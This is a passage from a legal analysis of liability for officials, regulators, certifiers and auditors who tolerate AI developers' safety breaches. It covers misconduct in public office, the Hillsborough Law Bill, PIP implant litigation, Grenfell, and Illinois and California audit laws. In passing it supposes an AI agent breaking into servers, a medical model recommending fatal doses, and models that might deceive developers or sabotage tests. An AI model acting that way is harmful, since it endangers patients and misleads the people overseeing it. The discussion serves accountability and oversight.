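| EU state liability | A rule meant to give patients rights; Article 79 is the best candidate | A sufficiently serious breach, which is plausible once officials had found that the developer broke the law | A direct link between the authority's inaction and his death | National immunity can't defeat a claim that meets the three conditions | Full compensation, but it would probably fail on the first condition |
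| EU liability under Article 340 | An obligation on the AI Office to act that was meant to protect patients | A sufficiently serious breach | A direct link, although the hospital and national authorities also made decisions | None, but the Office's discretion has a similar effect | Compensation from the EU; unlikely, since most of the Office's powers are optional |
| Human rights (Article 2) | To protect patients from a real and immediate risk to life | Officials knew of the risk and failed to take reasonable steps | Acting would have had a real prospect of saving him | The FCA's immunity has an exception for human rights claims; the EU is outside the Convention | A finding of violation and usually modest damages; the best chance of the five |

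## Criminal liability of individual officials

When a court awards damages against a regulator, taxpayers pay. The official who tolerated the breach usually loses nothing, and may have retired by then. Criminal law can punish that official personally, but only for conduct much worse than a poor decision. In England the closest offence is misconduct in public office, which judges developed over centuries and Parliament is considering replacing.

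### Misconduct in public office

Christopher Alder, a former paratrooper, died in a Hull police station in April 1998 after officers left him unconscious and face down on the floor. Prosecutors charged five officers with manslaughter and misconduct in public office, but the trial judge directed the jury to acquit them. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 2003)* (2004), the court held that people commit misconduct in public office if they:

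- are public officers acting in that role
- wilfully neglect their duty, or wilfully misconduct themselves
- do so badly enough to abuse the public's trust
- have no reasonable excuse or justification

"Wilfully" means that the officer knew the conduct was wrong or didn't care whether it was. The court set a high threshold that even a serious mistake doesn't meet.

An official can be criminally liable for failing to act. In *R v Dytham* (1979), a police constable watched from a short distance while a man was kicked to death outside a club, then drove away. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction.

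An official at an AI regulator could commit the same offence. If her job was to decide how to handle incident reports, and she discarded one because a friend worked for the developer, a jury might well convict her. It shouldn't convict an official who set the report aside to deal with a more serious one. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was hurt, though serious consequences make an abuse of trust easier to show.

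The maximum sentence for misconduct in public office is life imprisonment. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found the elements of the offence unclear and recommended replacing it with two new offences, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

### The Bill that would replace it

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, better known as the Hillsborough Law, would create those two offences. It is named after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football fans, after which the police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans (AP, 2026). Much of the Bill is about making officials tell the truth to inquiries. The House of Commons approved it unanimously in July 2026 (AP, 2026).

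AP expected the House of Lords to approve the Bill within weeks, but it was still in the Lords in late November. By October, peers had tabled amendments for its committee stage, when they examine a bill line by line. UK Parliament's *Committee stage Amendments on Public Office (Accountability) Bill* lists five from the Green peer Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb. Four would bring more bodies under the duties of candour and ethical conduct, which are separate from the misconduct offences. The Bill is expected to become law before the parliamentary session ends, according to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*.

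The clause numbers below are from the version of the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* that the Lords received. Clause 14 is numbered 13 in older commentary.

| | Existing offence | Clause 13: seriously improper acts | Clause 14: breach of duty to prevent death or serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Neglecting a duty, or other misconduct | Using, or failing to use, a power of office to benefit someone or harm someone | Breaching a duty, attached to the office, to prevent death or serious injury |
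| State of mind | Knew it was wrong, or didn't care | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was seriously improper | Knew, or ought to have known, of the duty, and caused the harm or risk intentionally or recklessly |
| Harm | None required | A benefit or detriment of any kind | Death or serious injury, or a significant risk of either |
| Seriousness | An abuse of the public's trust | Seriously improper in the eyes of a reasonable person | Far below what could reasonably be expected |
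| Maximum sentence | Life | 10 years | 14 years |

The Bill seems to narrow the existing offence for officials who simply neglect their work, although the Ministry of Justice writes that it doesn't intend to change the offence's scope. If an official ignored warnings out of laziness and an AI agent then broke into a company's servers, clause 14 wouldn't apply unless this put someone at risk of death or serious injury. Clause 13 would be a poor fit too, because the official wasn't trying to benefit or harm anyone.

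The existing offence would still cover conduct that began before the change and continued after it, so an official who was already ignoring a breach before the change and kept ignoring it could in theory still face a life sentence.

### Which AI officials hold public office

The Bill's list of public office holders includes ministers, civil servants and anyone who works for a government department. This covers staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a department, and staff at the medicines and medical devices agency. Working for a department includes exercising functions on its behalf, so an outside expert who tests models for the institute could also be covered. Office holders are covered whether or not they are paid for holding the office.

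Staff of other public bodies qualify if legislation, ministers or the Crown established the body, the government appoints all or most of its members, and the staff carry out public functions. Staff at Ofcom, the online safety regulator, appear to qualify. The Financial Conduct Authority is a harder case because it began as a private company, although the government appoints most of its board. Private certifiers generally don't qualify, and neither do officials at the EU's AI Office. Ministers could add other offices to the list through regulations that both Houses approve.

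### A duty that comes with the office

Under clause 14, an official on the list must also have a duty to prevent death or serious injury, and that duty must come from the office. The Ministry of Justice gives police officers, firefighters and members of the armed forces as examples, and refers to roles in which someone relies on the office holder for protection.

This probably excludes staff at the AI Security Institute, who have no power to stop a release. The medicines agency's staff are more likely to be covered, since patients depend on them to remove dangerous devices. But statutes usually give duties and powers to an agency or a minister rather than to a particular employee, so prosecutors would have to show that the duty had become the defendant's own, for instance because the agency had made him responsible for deciding on suspensions. The judge, not the jury, would decide whether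 the duty existed.

It seems the duty need not be one that would support a negligence claim. The police officers in *Tindall*, who left black ice unguarded, had seriously neglected their duty to the public without owing the dead driver a duty of care. Similar conduct might therefore satisfy this part of clause 14, even though the victim's family couldn't sue. That result would be defensible, because a prosecution punishes a wrong against the public and doesn't make taxpayers compensate anyone.

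In *The Scope of Criminal Liability for Omissions* (1989), the criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth challenged the conventional view that the law should punish omissions only in exceptional cases. He thought that people's responsibilities to each other justify some duties to act, but that the law has to give fair warning of them. An AI official has accepted a public role and can be trained in its duties, so punishing that official's failure to act is easier to justify than punishing a passer-by's. But the official can't tell from a vague instruction to "promote safe AI" when closing a file becomes a crime.

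### What the official knew and risked

An official can be guilty under clause 14 without knowing that the duty existed, as long as they ought to have known. The Ministry of Justice's notes describe the offence as requiring "an awareness" of the official's obligations, which is a stricter test than the clause sets.

The test for the danger is more demanding, because officials are reckless only if they are aware of a risk and take it unreasonably. An official who read that a medical model had recommended a fatal dose would be aware of a risk. An official who never opened the report might not be, however careless that was. But deliberately leaving every report unopened could show awareness that some contained serious warnings.

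The official must also have caused the harm or created a significant risk of it. Leaving a developer's risk in place should meet this test, because the Bill defines an "act" to include an omission, though a defence lawyer would argue that only the developer created the risk. A firefighter who refuses to enter a burning house would likewise meet the test without having started the fire.

The Bill doesn't define a "significant" risk. In the previous section's invented example, the release of a frontier model creates a 1% chance of an attack killing 10,000 people. The risk to each person in Britain is minute, but clause 14 refers only to "another person", so a court could consider the chance that anyone would die. It would then have to decide whether 1% is significant and whether the number of possible deaths affects the answer. Judges usually read criminal statutes narrowly when their wording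 is unclear, so a conviction on those facts seems unlikely.

Finally, the official's conduct must fall far below what could reasonably be expected in the circumstances. The ministry says this excludes honest mistakes and finely balanced operational decisions. Officials can also point to a reasonable excuse, such as an overwhelming caseload. Once they produce enough evidence to raise the issue, prosecutors must disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt.

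### Failing to use a power for someone's benefit

Clause 13 may suit some tolerated breaches better, because it covers officials who fail to use a power and doesn't require a duty to prevent injury. The benefit can go to someone other than the official and can include protecting a person's reputation. An official who shelved an inquiry so that a favoured developer could launch first might commit this offence, even if nobody was in physical danger.

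Allowing for a reasonable excuse leaves room for ordinary enforcement discretion. The Ministry of Justice says an official who overlooks a minor benefits infringement to uncover a larger fraud could have a reasonable excuse. An AI regulator might similarly delay action over a missing report while it gathers evidence about a dangerous model.

The Bill also creates a separate offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, for seriously improper acts that mislead the public. If an agency had received several warnings about a model and the agency's director publicly denied this, prosecutors might find it easier to prove that she lied than that she was responsible for the breach.

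### Would prosecutions make officials more careful?

Criminal liability can reach people who have left their jobs, when disciplinary proceedings may not. After Hillsborough, the police watchdog found that 12 officers would have faced gross misconduct proceedings had they not died or retired, AP reported. Police can also search for and seize internal messages, a power that the depositors who sued the Bank of England over BCCI lacked when they had to prove what officials were thinking.

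The main worry is that officials who fear prosecution will protect themselves instead of the public. In *Hill* (1989), a negligence case about the police hunt for a serial killer, the House of Lords feared that liability would put officers in "a detrimentally defensive frame of mind". At an AI regulator, staff might suspend useful medical models after a single complaint, or avoid putting their doubts in writing. Engineers who could earn more at a developer might refuse to join.

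The high thresholds in clause 14 should reassure most officials. Prosecutions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland would also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so an angry developer or victim couldn't start one alone. But the recklessness test gives officials a reason not to find out about dangers. An agency could reduce this by requiring staff to open and log every incident report, and disciplining those who don't.

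Clause 13 gives officials more reason to worry, because they could go to prison for an act they didn't realise was seriously improper. PoliticsHome's opinion article *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) called in late October for closer examination of the Bill, and this clause deserves it.

### Commanders who don't punish their soldiers

International criminal law goes further, because superiors can be guilty for failing to punish crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or refer them for prosecution. Civilian superiors must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information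 about them. The crimes must also result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and lawyers disagree about how this requirement applies when the superior's only failure was not to punish.

Superior responsibility applies only when the offenders are the superior's subordinates. A regulator that can suspend a model and fine its developer might appear to have effective control, which international tribunals generally define as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. But those powers do not by themselves make the developer a subordinate, just as the power to arrest a burglar does not make a police officer the burglar's superior.

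Commanders direct soldiers who fight on their side and must obey them. A regulator doesn't hire or direct a developer's engineers, and the developer can challenge the regulator's orders in court. A developer's chief executive is closer to a commander. In 2000 the international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, who ran a tea factory, partly because employees under his control had taken part in the genocide.

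Criminal law doesn't require even military commanders to do the impossible. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba of responsibility for atrocities his troops committed in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges hadn't properly considered how being in another country limited what he could do.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it won't apply to a skipped safety test. Its duty to refer crimes to authorities that can prosecute them is still a useful model for AI, because an institute without the power to punish a developer can report a breach to an agency that has it.

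### Managers who could have stopped a crime

American law has a similar rule for people who run businesses. In the early 1970s, FDA inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain. The agency warned the company's president, John Park, but inspectors later found more evidence of rats. Park said he had delegated the problem to reliable staff, but he was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and hadn't done so.

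Lawyers call this the responsible relation doctrine and often describe it as liability without fault. In *A Fresh Look at the Responsible Relation Doctrine* (2006), the legal scholar Todd Aagaard argued that it is better understood as a way of punishing omissions. On his view, managers are guilty because they failed to prevent a violation their position required them to prevent. Whether they must also have known about it depends on the statute the company broke.

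Courts use the responsible corporate officer doctrine against people who share responsibility for the business that broke the law, so a regulator's power to stop a breach would not be enough for liability. The FDA's inspectors knew about the rats before Park did, and nobody treated them as accomplices. The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, but breaches of SB 53 and the RAISE Act lead to civil penalties.

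### The failed Flint prosecutions

Michigan prosecutors charged 15 state and local officials over the Flint water crisis in 2016 and 2017, including several state regulators responsible for drinking water. Seven pleaded no contest to misdemeanours. In June 2019 a new team of prosecutors dropped the remaining cases and started again, saying the original investigation had been inadequate.

The new team announced charges against nine people in January 2021. Former governor Rick Snyder faced two counts of wilful neglect of duty, each carrying up to a year in jail. Nick Lyon, the former state health director, faced nine counts of involuntary manslaughter over deaths from Legionnaires' disease.

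Prosecutors had obtained these charges through an unusual procedure in which a single judge heard evidence in secret and issued the indictments. In June 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that state law didn't allow a judge to do this. Lower courts dismissed the charges, and the prosecutors gave up in October 2023. No case had reached trial, so no jury decided whether the officials' inaction was criminal. Neither team charged anyone at the EPA.

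California and New York, the American states with the most developed frontier AI laws, have comparable offences. In California, a public officer who wilfully fails to perform a legal duty commits a misdemeanour. An attorney general who ignored a breach of SB 53 wouldn't be guilty of this, because the statute doesn't require him to sue. New York punishes public servants who knowingly refrain from performing a duty in order to gain a benefit or deprive someone else of one. An official at DIGIT who hid a developer's report in return for a job offer could commit that offence, but one who neglected the report out of laziness probably wouldn't.

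### An official closes the file

Suppose the Bill is in force by 2029, and Owen Price of the medicines agency is the official responsible for the model that killed Daniel, the patient in the previous section's example. The agency's rules require Owen to suspend any device that poses a serious risk to life. In March he reads that the model has already recommended two fatal doses. He emails a colleague that the model "will kill someone sooner or later", but that suspending it would embarrass the chief executive, who had approved it. He closes the file without suspending the model, and Daniel dies in September.

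Owen could well be guilty under clause 14. He is a civil servant, his email shows that he knew of the risk, and sparing his boss embarrassment isn't a reasonable excuse. If prosecutors charged him with creating a significant risk, they wouldn't have to prove that a suspension would have saved Daniel. His best defence would be that the agency's internal rules didn't impose a legal duty on him personally. In case that defence succeeded, prosecutors could also charge him under clause 13, since his reason for not using a power was to protect someone's reputation.

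Now suppose Owen had 60 other files, chose to work first on a device that had already injured several patients, and asked the hospitals to double-check every dose in the meantime. Daniel would still be dead, and Owen might have made the wrong choice, but clause 14 isn't meant to punish this kind of operational decision.

The result could also change if Owen's director had ordered him to close the file. If she had read the same reports, prosecutors could charge her as well, provided her own office gave her a duty to protect patients. Her order wouldn't automatically excuse Owen, though a jury might expect less of a junior official who had objected and been overruled. If she had given the order without knowing what the file contained, and Owen hadn't told her, the case against him would be stronger and the case against her would probably fail.

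## Liability of standards bodies, certifiers and auditors

Private organisations do some of the work of checking AI developers, and the developers often pay them for it. They don't have a regulator's powers, but they usually don't have its immunity either, so an injured person may be able to sue them for ordinary negligence. How far they share responsibility for a breach depends largely on which of these jobs they do:

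- A standards body writes technical rules for companies to follow, such as how to measure a model's error rate.
- A certifier checks a product or a company's procedures against such rules and issues a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw.
- An auditor examines how a company has behaved over a period, often a year, and reports what it found.

People often confuse setting standards, certifying and auditing, partly because one organisation may do several of them. The British Standards Institution, for example, writes standards, and companies in the same group certify products.

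It normally makes sense to accuse only certifiers and auditors of tolerating a known breach, because they see companies' records and can withdraw a certificate or refuse to sign a favourable report. A standards committee rarely hears about a particular company's breach and has given no approval to withdraw, though the standards body may still be to blame for a bad rule.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

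Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. As many as 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. EU law required a notified body to approve the design and PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which did this work from 1997 until French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and thousands of women sued TÜV.

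One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000. TÜV had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with notice, and had not checked its business records. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test medical devices or examine the manufacturer's records. But once it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a patient can claim damages from one.

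German and French courts then reached different results:

| Date | Court | Claim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | More than 1,600 women, and several distributors | TÜV had to pay each woman €3,000 as a first instalment |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | The same case | Reversed; TÜV was not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | About 20,000 other women | TÜV had to pay €60 million, again €3,000 each; it appealed |
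| June 2017 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | Schmitt's €40,000 | Dismissed |
| October 2018 | France's Court of Cassation | The 2013 case | Overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a rehearing in Paris |
| February 2020 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | A health insurer's claim for about €50,000 spent on removing implants | Sent back to a lower court, because German law could make a notified body liable |
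| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | The 2013 case, by then covering about 2,700 women | TÜV had been negligent |

Schmitt lost because she couldn't show that TÜV had any evidence of a problem. The French litigation focused more on PIP's purchases. PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making, and purchasing was part of the quality system that TÜV was supposed to check. On this reasoning, a certifier has evidence of a breach if it has the relevant figures, even if it never compares them.

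The French approach seems better suited to AI, where a certifier will mostly see records rather than a physical product. If a developer claims to have run 5,000 safety tests but its computing logs show only enough activity for 500, a competent certifier should notice. This approach risks hindsight bias, because two numbers that obviously conflict after a scandal may have been hundreds of pages apart in the original files.

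None of these women had to prove bad faith, unlike the depositors who sued the Bank of England over BCCI. A certifier is therefore a much more realistic target for a damages claim than a regulator, provided it actually checked the product that caused the harm. (Whether the state is liable for supervising certifiers badly is a separate question.)

English courts also distinguish between kinds of harm. In *Marc Rich* (1995), the House of Lords held that a ship classification society owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost when a damaged ship sank after the society's surveyor had let it sail. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. A patient injured by a certified AI model would probably rely on the aircraft case, while a company whose servers were hacked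 would have to overcome the ship case.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the AI Act, some providers of high-risk systems can certify their own compliance, while others need a notified body to do it. Notified bodies will mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring tools will assess their own tools. No notified body assesses general-purpose models, so no certifier under the Act can share the blame if a frontier developer skips a dangerous-capability test.

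The rules for certifiers are stricter than those for most of the overseers in earlier sections. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. It must also give its reasons and tell the national authority that designated it. However, most of the high-risk duties don't start until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

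Suppose a notified body has certified a facial recognition system that controls access to a chemical plant. In March 2029 the provider discovers that an update has made the system let strangers in. The Act requires the provider to tell the notified body about such a risk. That message would show that the notified body knew of the risk and when it was told, which is evidence that Schmitt lacked. If the notified body then sets no deadline for fixing the system and leaves the certificate in force, it has tolerated a breach.

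If the authority that designated a notified body has sufficient reason to think the body is failing in its duties, it must investigate. If it confirms the failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the designation if the member state won't. For a company whose business is certification, losing its designation could be worse than a fine.

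A fine is less certain, because the Act's list of finable breaches leaves out the article on suspending certificates. The list does include the notified bodies' duties to be independent and competent and to assess systems properly, so an authority would have to argue that ignoring the provider's message also broke one of those duties.

Someone injured by an intruder at the plant would have to sue under national law, as the PIP claimants did. The Act requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability, so some money should be available for claims. But the Act doesn't set a minimum amount, and a policy large enough for one accident may not cover 20,000 claimants.

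EU legislators responded to the PIP breast implant scandal by requiring surprise visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires only periodic audits of the provider's quality system, and lets the notified body run extra tests. A developer that knows the date of an audit could hide evidence beforehand, as PIP did before TÜV's audits.

### When the authors of a standard are liable

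William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984, before there was a direct test for the virus. The blood bank had followed the standards of its trade association, the American Association of Blood Banks. Those standards didn't require a hepatitis test that would have excluded many high-risk donors. A jury found the association 30% responsible, and its share of the damages was $405,000.

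New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Snyder* (1996). The association had great control over its members because it inspected and accredited them and wrote their standards. Very few blood banks could ignore it, and it had encouraged hospitals, patients and the government to rely on its expertise. The judges thought an organisation with that much influence had to use reasonable care.

California's Court of Appeal disagreed three years later in *N.N.V.* (1999), a similar claim against the same association on behalf of a child. The court gave more weight to the scientific uncertainty about AIDS in the early 1980s and to the distance between a national association and an individual patient. The association had influenced the blood bank's own decision about testing but hadn't controlled it. The judges also feared that liability would discourage professional bodies from giving advice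 while the science was unsettled.

Both courts had a point, and *N.N.V.* is especially relevant to AI because of the scientific uncertainty. Experts still disagree about how to test for deception or sabotage, and a committee that recommends the best available test shouldn't be liable because researchers later find a better one. But this defence weakens as evidence accumulates. In *Meneely* (2000), a Washington appeals court held a swimming pool trade association liable for a diver's paralysis, although it had only written a standard. The association had learned that some divers would hit the bottom of pools built to its standard, but hadn't changed the standard.

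In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are preparing harmonised standards for high-risk AI through a joint committee, JTC 21. Hummel and colleagues write that these standards will fill in the details of the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

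JTC 21 can't do much about a particular breach, because it can't demand a company's records, fine it or withdraw its certificate. If committee members learn that a developer is falsely claiming to meet a standard, they can report it to a market surveillance authority, as anyone can. The committee has more control when the standard itself is flawed, because it can propose a correction. Corrections can take years, but the Commission can withdraw its reference to the standard in the meantime, which ends the presumption of conformity.

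A damages claim against CEN or CENELEC would be novel. The claimant could argue, as in *Snyder*, that the presumption of conformity makes the standard very hard to ignore and that the public relies on it. The defence would answer that providers can comply in other ways and that the Commission, not the committee, gave the standard its legal effect. That answer seems strong unless committee members knew the standard was dangerous and kept quiet.

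### What went wrong at Grenfell

In June 2017, a fire spread through the cladding on the outside walls of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. In September 2024, the public inquiry concluded that manufacturers had deceived the market about their products. It also criticised two organisations that builders relied on to catch such deception.

In 2014 the manufacturer Celotex fire-tested a wall containing its insulation at the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory. The wall also contained fire-resistant boards, placed where they would help it pass, and the laboratory's report didn't mention them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found the laboratory complicit in this. An AI evaluator would do something similar if it tested a model with extra safeguards that the public version lacked, then left them out of its report.

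The other was the British Board of Agrément, which issued certificates for building products, including the cladding panels later used on the tower. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had kept damaging fire test results from the board. The inquiry accepted that Arconic had been dishonest, but said the deception had worked largely because the board was incompetent and didn't insist on its own checks. It also criticised the board's "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". The board needed to attract manufacturers as clients while judging their products, and the inquiry found it had failed to manage that conflict.

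The inquiry's findings show how assurance can fail without anyone taking a bribe. They don't establish that either organisation owed damages, because the inquiry had no power to decide who was legally liable. In both cases builders received a document that made a dangerous product look safe, though complicity in hiding the boards deserves much more blame than failing to press a dishonest client.

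### What an Illinois auditor has to report

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*. Some summaries give 2027 as the starting date because most of the law, SB 315, takes effect then. The audits themselves don't start until 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build up the necessary expertise, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out. (The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary.)

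The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't directly cover it.

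The auditor has no duty to report a breach to the state. It gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but generally must describe and justify what it removed.

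An auditor's finding can take months to reach the state. If an auditor discovers on 1 March 2028 that a developer has skipped a promised test, and delivers its report on 1 September, the developer can wait until 1 October to tell the state. The model could be in use for 214 days after the discovery before any official learns of the skipped test from the audit.

An auditor that warned the state sooner would be taking a risk. The law lets developers bind their auditors to confidentiality and even restrict their note-taking. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees and don't mention auditors. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but a skipped test isn't one unless something much worse follows. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against an auditor that had reported a serious danger, but few auditors would want to rely on that.

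The Illinois General Assembly's text sets no penalty for an auditor that ignores a breach. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to large developers. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have introduced annual audits two years earlier and let the state seek penalties from an auditor that knowingly made a material misrepresentation in its report.

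The Illinois law creates no private claim, but it leaves rights and remedies under other laws intact, so an injured person could still sue the auditor for negligence. The obvious basis would be the Good Samaritan rule, which courts applied to the EPA over the Flint water crisis. Evidence that a hospital bought a model after reading a favourable audit summary would help to show reliance. The claimant would still need to prove that an honest report would have prevented the injury.

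The audit may also create evidence against the state. The attorney general and the agency have to review developers' incident reports, but no provision requires them to read the audits or act on them. But once they have received an audit report describing a breach, they can't easily claim that nobody told them about it.

### California's registered and designated auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, which together set out a framework for independent AI audits, CIO Dive reported. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor.

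AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors can sell or conduct audits of the systems a company uses to comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must tell its client about deficiencies, gaps in the evidence and whether the client followed its own safety standards. It must also keep its supporting documents for at least 10 years, which would make it easier to prove later what the auditor knew. But it doesn't have to send its findings or documents to the state.

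Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state can then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. An auditor that left a known breach out of its report would risk these penalties, because it must report its actual results, but it would meet its legal duty by telling the client about the breach, even if it then stayed silent while the client ignored the warning.

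The bill's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It protects an auditor's employee who tells the authorities that the auditor has broken the audit rules, but not one who reports that the client has broken a safety rule.

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme under which the state can designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, but the state has until 2028 to work out the application rules. The state must also develop procedures for ending a designation, under which it considers misleading reports, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. Knowingly ignoring a client's breach would seem to be conduct of that kind.

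The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires designated organisations to report to the state every year on their own methods, governance and funding. It does not give them or their clients immunity. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant but does not settle the case.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU notified bodies |
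| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the developer have to use one? | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No | Yes, for some high-risk systems |
| Must the checker report a breach to the state? | No; the developer sends a redacted audit report | No; the report goes to the client | No | It must report that it has suspended, restricted or withdrawn a certificate |
| What can the state do if it ignores a breach? | Nothing under this law | Remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, if it broke the audit rules | Suspend or end its designation | Restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and possibly fine it |
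| Is it immune from damages claims? | No | No | No | No, and it normally has to carry insurance |

Damages claims by investors would be difficult in California even without immunity. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a financial auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, though people the auditor meant to influence may sue over a negligent misstatement. The ruling concerned financial losses, so it is less of an obstacle for someone who suffers a physical injury.

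The rules for American financial auditors also show what a stronger reporting duty could look like. If an auditor of a listed company finds a serious illegal act and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor must report to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the company doesn't, the auditor must send the Commission its report within another business day, even if it resigns. Federal law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it wrote in that report, a narrow immunity that encourages reporting. An equivalent rule in Illinois could have alerted the attorney general to the skipped test in days or weeks instead of seven months.

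### When the audited company pays

Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on an audit's results, and Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. AB 1405 treats reasonable pay for an audit as acceptable in itself. The bans on results-based pay stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can hire a more agreeable one next year. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so losing one client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income.

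The prospect of a job with a client creates a similar temptation for auditors. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The final law, as CalMatters reproduces it, bans the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to be assigned an auditor at random instead. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers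 made these changes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer.

Illinois could try something similar through the fee it already charges large developers for a share of the cost of running the law. It could add the cost of audits to that fee and assign the auditors itself. Having the state do the audits would solve the payment problem, but the state would then be checking its own work. For that reason, the British government decided after the Grenfell fire against having a construction regulator certify products itself.

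### Taking away a private regulator's licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more ambitious role for private overseers. A government commission would license several competing private regulators, and developers could choose to join one. The regulator would set safety standards and audit each developer once a year. In return, developers would be protected from damages claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

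The commission can revoke a private regulator's licence for negligence, and Ball gives the example of ignoring a developer's non-compliance. This power addresses tolerated breaches more directly than the Illinois or California laws do. It may be easier to use than a rule requiring proof of intent, since the commission would only have to show carelessness.

SB 813 has some of the same origins. The California Senate Office of Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. That version of the bill would also have set up a state commission. The final law leaves out both the commission and any protection from damages claims.

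Ball argues that competition encourages private regulators to find better and cheaper ways to check developers. But when choosing a regulator, developers might also compare how often each one punishes its members. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom, and relies on the commission's regular audits and licence reviews to prevent it. That moves much of the burden of oversight back to a government body, which would need the expertise to recognise a missed breach and the resolve to act on it.

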